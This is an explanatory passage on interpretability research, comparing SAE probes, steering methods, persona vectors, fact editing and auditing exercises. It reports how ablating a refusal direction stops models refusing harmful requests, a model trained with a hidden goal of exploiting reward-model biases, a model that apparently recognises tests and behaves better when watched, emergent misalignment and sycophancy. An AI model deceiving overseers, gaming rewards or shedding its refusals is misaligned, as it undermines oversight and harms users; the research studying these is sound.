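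Access to a network's internals should help us choose among interpretations. Chalmers notes that Davidson let the interpreter use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. We might find one internal state that varies with the drivers' credence and another that varies with how much they mind delays. But someone has to decide which state counts as the belief and which as the desire, and the tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of interpretations even though researchers could examine every part of it. The ambiguity matters less for some purposes. If every interpretation that fits a model's behaviour and internals includes the goal of hiding something from its users, we can act without choosing among them.

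### Is the proposition the right unit?

People report beliefs in sentences, but the information in a network may not divide up the same way. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) claims that a language model's credences attach to phrasings, not propositions. If so, the model could assign different credences to "the bridge is closed" and "you can't cross the bridge", and there would be no fact about how strongly it believes what they have in common. According to the paper, a pure language model whose credences stayed coherent across paraphrases and translations would refute this claim.

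The experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether a network's states can be described as beliefs. The edit that changed where a model placed the Eiffel Tower worked in only one direction, and the models trained on facts about invented people failed to recall those facts when the question changed form. But one swap from "France" to "China" changed the answers to four different questions, which is hard to explain if the model stores each phrasing separately.

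In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. There is no good answer to whether the altered model believes that the passage is in Spanish. The unaltered model's answers about the language are consistent with how it continues the passage, so "it believes the passage is in Spanish" is a convenient summary, but it covers two mechanisms that can produce conflicting behaviour.

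Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude and that researchers may have to replace them with better categories. He also allows attitudes whose content is more like a map than a sentence, such as a mouse's sense of where things are. The curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line might be an example. Including such attitudes makes the theory more likely to fit a network, but they would be harder to record in a log that people can read.

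### Beliefs without matching parts

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system without looking for them inside it. As with Newell's knowledge level, we assume that the system acts rationally to get what it wants. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict its behaviour from that. If the predictions are good, we are entitled to say that it has those beliefs and desires. The stance is compatible with tacit knowledge, because it doesn't require a separate internal item for each belief. It is also compatible with underdetermination, because it treats two interpretations that predict equally well as equally good.

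In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) in effect test whether the stance works for language models. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as the model's degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For instance, if a model's answers suggest a credence of 0.7 that a bridge is closed, that number should help predict which route the model recommends. They find that beliefs usefully describe highly capable models, and that models generally become more predictable in this way as they become more capable.

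This result makes sense if capable models are also more consistent. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and directing their behaviour at a common purpose. Without some consistency, the stance would be of little use, because we would have to attribute a new set of beliefs to the model each time a prompt was rephrased.

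The stance makes no claim about where a belief is, so an engineer can't use it to work out what to change to correct one. It also can't distinguish between systems that behave alike for different reasons, such as a person and Block's machine with its list of conversations. Its predictions are only as good as the behaviour that someone has seen. Observers who had only watched Claude Sonnet 4.5 refrain from blackmail would probably have concluded that it didn't want to blackmail anyone. They could have found out more by making the scenario more convincing, if they had thought to do so. The researchers who looked inside the model found the words "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything, which gave them a reason to doubt the test.

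## Which levels have helped people predict and change what models do?

Many tasks can be done more easily without looking inside a model. For example, you can get a model to write about coffee by asking it to, and you can catch harmful requests by training a simple classifier. From 2025 onwards, several groups compared interpretability methods with such alternatives on tasks that matter outside interpretability research.

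### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect users who want to do harm. They compared a linear probe, which can use every number in an activation vector, with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. All the probes read the same layer of Gemma 2 9B.

The team expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe that can use every number may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

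To test this, they trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful request. The test set used different jailbreaks and harmless instructions from the training set.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. (As with the truth probes, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 together could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of what the team had expected.

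The SAE's dictionary was missing some of the information, which mattered mainly for unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt but by less than 0.002 on familiar ones.

It's hard to say what this implies about SAEs in general. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with only 20 latents. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Still, the linear probe works for catching harmful requests, and it works better than the latents.

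*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison on many more datasets. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that SAE probes don't consistently beat the alternatives, even in difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues report that the SAE probes did better only rarely, mainly when many of the training labels were wrong.

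The latents did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data that it hadn't planned to look for. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws like this by simpler means, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

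### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, tested them on two sizes of Gemma 2. It took 500 concepts from the labels of latents in a public set of SAEs. For each concept, it collected 72 texts that express it and 72 that don't. Each method had to detect the concept in new texts and make the model include it in its answers to ordinary instructions.

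The simplest way to steer with these examples is to use a difference of means. Let v be the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, rescaled to length 1. While the model writes, the researchers replace each activation h at one layer with

h_new = h + αv

where α sets the strength. To steer with an SAE, they use a latent's direction as v. To steer with a probe, they use the direction that the probe has learned to read.

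A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for addressing the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero for anything makes the whole score zero. A model that answers every question by chanting "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets nothing. The table shows averages over two layers in each model:

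| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

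Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 themselves. It learns a single direction that has to be good at both jobs.

Detecting concepts was fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the texts must have contained words that identified the concept. The steering results are more informative. Prompting performed best, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference-of-means steering hardly changed.

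The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A good direction for measuring a feature can be a poor one for changing it, as the earlier example with two overlapping features showed. Switching to the latent that best detected each concept in the labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

### What later work changed

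Later studies got better results with SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that affect the output, and reports that few do both. Automatic labels usually describe the inputs a latent responds to, so they are a poor guide to which latent to steer with. Choosing latents by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAEs' AxBench score.

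Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also blamed the labels. They replaced the labels with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, and kept the best 50 matches. For several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA fine-tuning. It still worked less well than prompting, though Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison a little unfair because the model was trained to follow prompts.

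This is good evidence that a well-labelled latent can steer a model reasonably well. It doesn't show that a dictionary contains a good latent for whatever someone wants to change, since Jørgensen and Hansen scored only latents that had passed their selection. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, and think it is more useful for checking labels than for products.

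Prompting no longer ranks first on AxBench. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. The best version scored higher than prompting on both sizes of Gemma because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the question.

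AxBench can miss other kinds of damage, because it doesn't test knowledge, mathematics or safety. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, added tests of these and compared 23 methods on the same two models. No activation-steering method both expressed the concept more strongly than prompting and did as little harm overall. On the larger model, the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept mark by 1.30 out of a possible 2, but lost an average of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. With non-English prompts, steering often kept its effect, but the answers lost more fluency and relevance.

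The methods' ranking depends partly on how Yang and colleagues combine the side effects into one number. The strength of steering can also be adjusted smoothly, an advantage their ranking doesn't capture. But after two years of work on activations, researchers have not yet found a clearly better way to make a model talk about something than asking it to in the prompt.

### Coffee and coffins

*AxBench* reports averages, which don't show what a failure looks like. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives examples of failures from repeating some of Anthropic's SAE demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with public dictionaries. The simple cases worked. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but it wrote about coffee when the researchers amplified a latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms".

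Other latents had less predictable effects. When the researchers slightly amplified one for tennis, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. When they doubled the strength, the model chose tennis but then wrote a paragraph about other sports. A latent labelled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff", and suppressing it made the model avoid the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic output in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

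The researchers found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in their labels across the model's 32 layers. Three had identical labels but were active on different words and had different effects, so someone choosing a latent by its label could not know which one to use.

The paper's examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often steering fails. Its advice to judge a latent by what it does rather than by its label agrees with the larger studies. *SteerCheck* (2026) cites evidence that steering vectors in general, not only those from SAEs, are brittle when the prompts change, and that the choice of activations used to derive a vector can determine whether it works.

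### Refusal and character traits

The most impressive results for steering come from broad dispositions rather than topics. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues took the average activation of a chat model on harmful instructions, subtracted its average on harmless ones, and rescaled the result to get a direction r of length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation:

h_new = h − (r · h) r

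Removing a single direction from the activations of 13 open models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This gave researchers a good way to control refusal without knowing how a model recognises harm or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal.

Persona vectors extend this approach to character traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the method, which researchers introduced in 2025. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They did this for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up).

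These persona vectors can help predict what further training will do. A model that learns to write insecure code sometimes also becomes malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training shifts the activations along the "evil" direction, apparently because that is an easier way to fit the examples than learning the narrow habit alone. The coarse description, in terms of persona vectors, therefore helps predict the malicious behavior, which could not be predicted from the finer description of the training data as "examples of insecure code", even though that description is accurate.

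The vectors can also prevent some of the change. In preventative steering, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during further training, then remove the vector. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, training should build less of it into the weights. Researchers had previously recommended this method because the models kept their general knowledge.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it affected anything else. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with different amounts of the matching vector, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The figures below are for no vector and for the largest amount of the hallucination vector:

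| Model | Harmful requests that succeed | Hallucination score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector for hallucination therefore did much more to restore refusals than to reduce hallucination. Much of this may have been repair, because the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusal by itself. After training on the sycophancy data, Llama gave in to only about 8% of harmful requests. The side effect was welcome, but nobody would have predicted it from the vector's name.

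With the sycophancy vector, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark, while compliance with unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. These are single runs, so differences this small may not mean much. General knowledge barely changed in any of the experiments, so testing it alone would not have revealed these effects.

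A vector can also control a trait without being the model's own representation of it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, extracted without sycophancy in mind. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one. Successful steering therefore can't show which direction is *the* sycophancy direction, although, as the paper points out, the difference in direction doesn't prove that the role vectors work through a different mechanism.

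### Where a fact is and where to change it

Fact editing is the clearest example of how a good explanation of a model's behavior can fail to show how to change it. Researchers use causal tracing to identify which layers are important for recalling a fact. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether it helps to edit the fact in those layers. They found that the tracing result for a fact was almost no use in predicting the best layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where, according to tracing, the fact was not stored.

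The residual stream helps explain this, because every layer adds its output to the same running total. Suppose layer 6 gives "Paris" a lead of 4 points over "Rome", and layer 10 doesn't change that lead. Tracing would correctly pick out layer 6. But someone could edit layer 10 to subtract 8 points from the lead whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower. "Rome" would then win by 4, even though layer 10 played no part in recalling the fact before the edit.

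However, layer 6 still writes "Paris" into the residual stream, and any component between layers 6 and 10 can read it. A question that uses the original fact by another route might therefore produce the old answer.

In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which parts of a model to change when editing or removing facts. In one approach, similar to causal tracing, the researchers looked for components that preserve the model's output. In another, they analyzed the mechanism to find the components that look up facts about a subject. Changes to the lookup components held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format, and were harder to undo by retraining the model.

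So explanations can still be useful for control, despite Hase's result. An edit that only changes an answer can be made in many places, and locating the fact may not help anyone choose among them. It is harder to keep the old fact from coming back, as a developer removing dangerous knowledge must do, and knowing how the model retrieves the fact helps with that.

### Looking for an unknown problem

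Steering or editing a model requires already knowing what to change. To test whether interpretability can reveal an unknown problem, researchers run auditing exercises, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and others try to find it.

In an Anthropic exercise from early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

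The winning teams used SAE latents, searches of the training data, and conversations with the model. Latents can provide clues that a probe can't, because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. But searching the training data by meaning, which needs no interpretability, also worked well. The exercise therefore shows the value of access more clearly than the value of any one level of description. The training data also contained text about the flaw, which helped the auditors, but there might be no such text for a goal that arose by accident.

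Anthropic has also used these methods before releasing a model. Its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared SAE latents from before and after the later stages of training. Latents connected with fake or suspicious content had become more active in tests of the model's behaviour. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model sometimes behaved worse. The later J-lens experiment had a similar result.

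In these cases, the latents led researchers to suspect that the model recognised it was being tested, and an intervention then provided some evidence for this. Neither explained how the model recognises a test, but the suspicion was still useful for deciding how far to trust a test score.

There is less evidence of success outside such exercises. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) calls this a missed opportunity for the field. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one predicted the problem or found the fix by studying circuits or directions.

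### Pragmatists and reverse engineers

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind responded to these results by giving fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they will eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting a model that fakes good behaviour. Besides the probing result, the team considered that other groups had reported similar disappointments with steering and with removing knowledge, and that the few successes were mostly on rather contrived tasks. The team still expects SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

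In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others at DeepMind generalised this into an approach they called pragmatic interpretability. They argued that researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and use whatever method works best, even if it is very simple. This protects researchers from fooling themselves with attractive pictures. Its weakness is that measurable tasks usually concern known problems. DeepMind's linear probe needed thousands of prompts with the right labels, and if a model has a goal that researchers haven't thought of, they can't collect labelled examples of it.

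In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that it was a mistake to start from small parts. Large models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules. A large model's weights take up about a terabyte, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model could presumably have been much smaller. A short explanation will also leave out the unusual cases where accidents happen.

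The essay also cites the field's record. One popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier produced nearly the same pictures after researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A DeepMind team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that its explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks prefers a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them.

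Persona vectors and the refusal direction support this view, since they predict or control broad behaviour without any account of the parts. But the argument about unusual cases applies to them just as much. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and Tang and colleagues found large effects that the name of a direction did not suggest. Nor did top-down methods win on AxBench. A standard technique from representation engineering scored 0.127 for steering, below the SAE latents. (AxBench uses many narrow concepts, often single words, so it may be a poor test of methods meant for broad traits.)

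Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, took the opposite view in December 2025. He argued that the field should go on trying to reverse-engineer whole models, partly because, he said, circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful. The best argument for this view is that understanding a mechanism can help people predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. OpenAI's description of the bracket circuit let researchers predict correctly when the circuit would fail, whereas a steering vector comes with no account of when it will stop working. Knowing the mechanism also gave better control in Guo's edits.

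Those successes are small, though. The bracket circuit comes from a tiny model, and Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying explanations for only a minority of prompts. Supporters can fairly say that a few years is a short time to reverse-engineer something so complicated. This is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide this year whether to release a model.

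Chris Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench* and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, defends the field without claiming that it has made AI safer. He argues that a neural network should be easier to understand than a living cell because it is a closed system that people built, and biologists still try to understand cells. He also thinks that in any science, causal theories, which predict the effects of interventions, eventually lead to better technology. Some analysis of networks already has. For example, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer.

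Potts concedes that interpretability has no success story in safety yet. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large and varied teams of people and AIs that try to make the model misbehave. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, expecting those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
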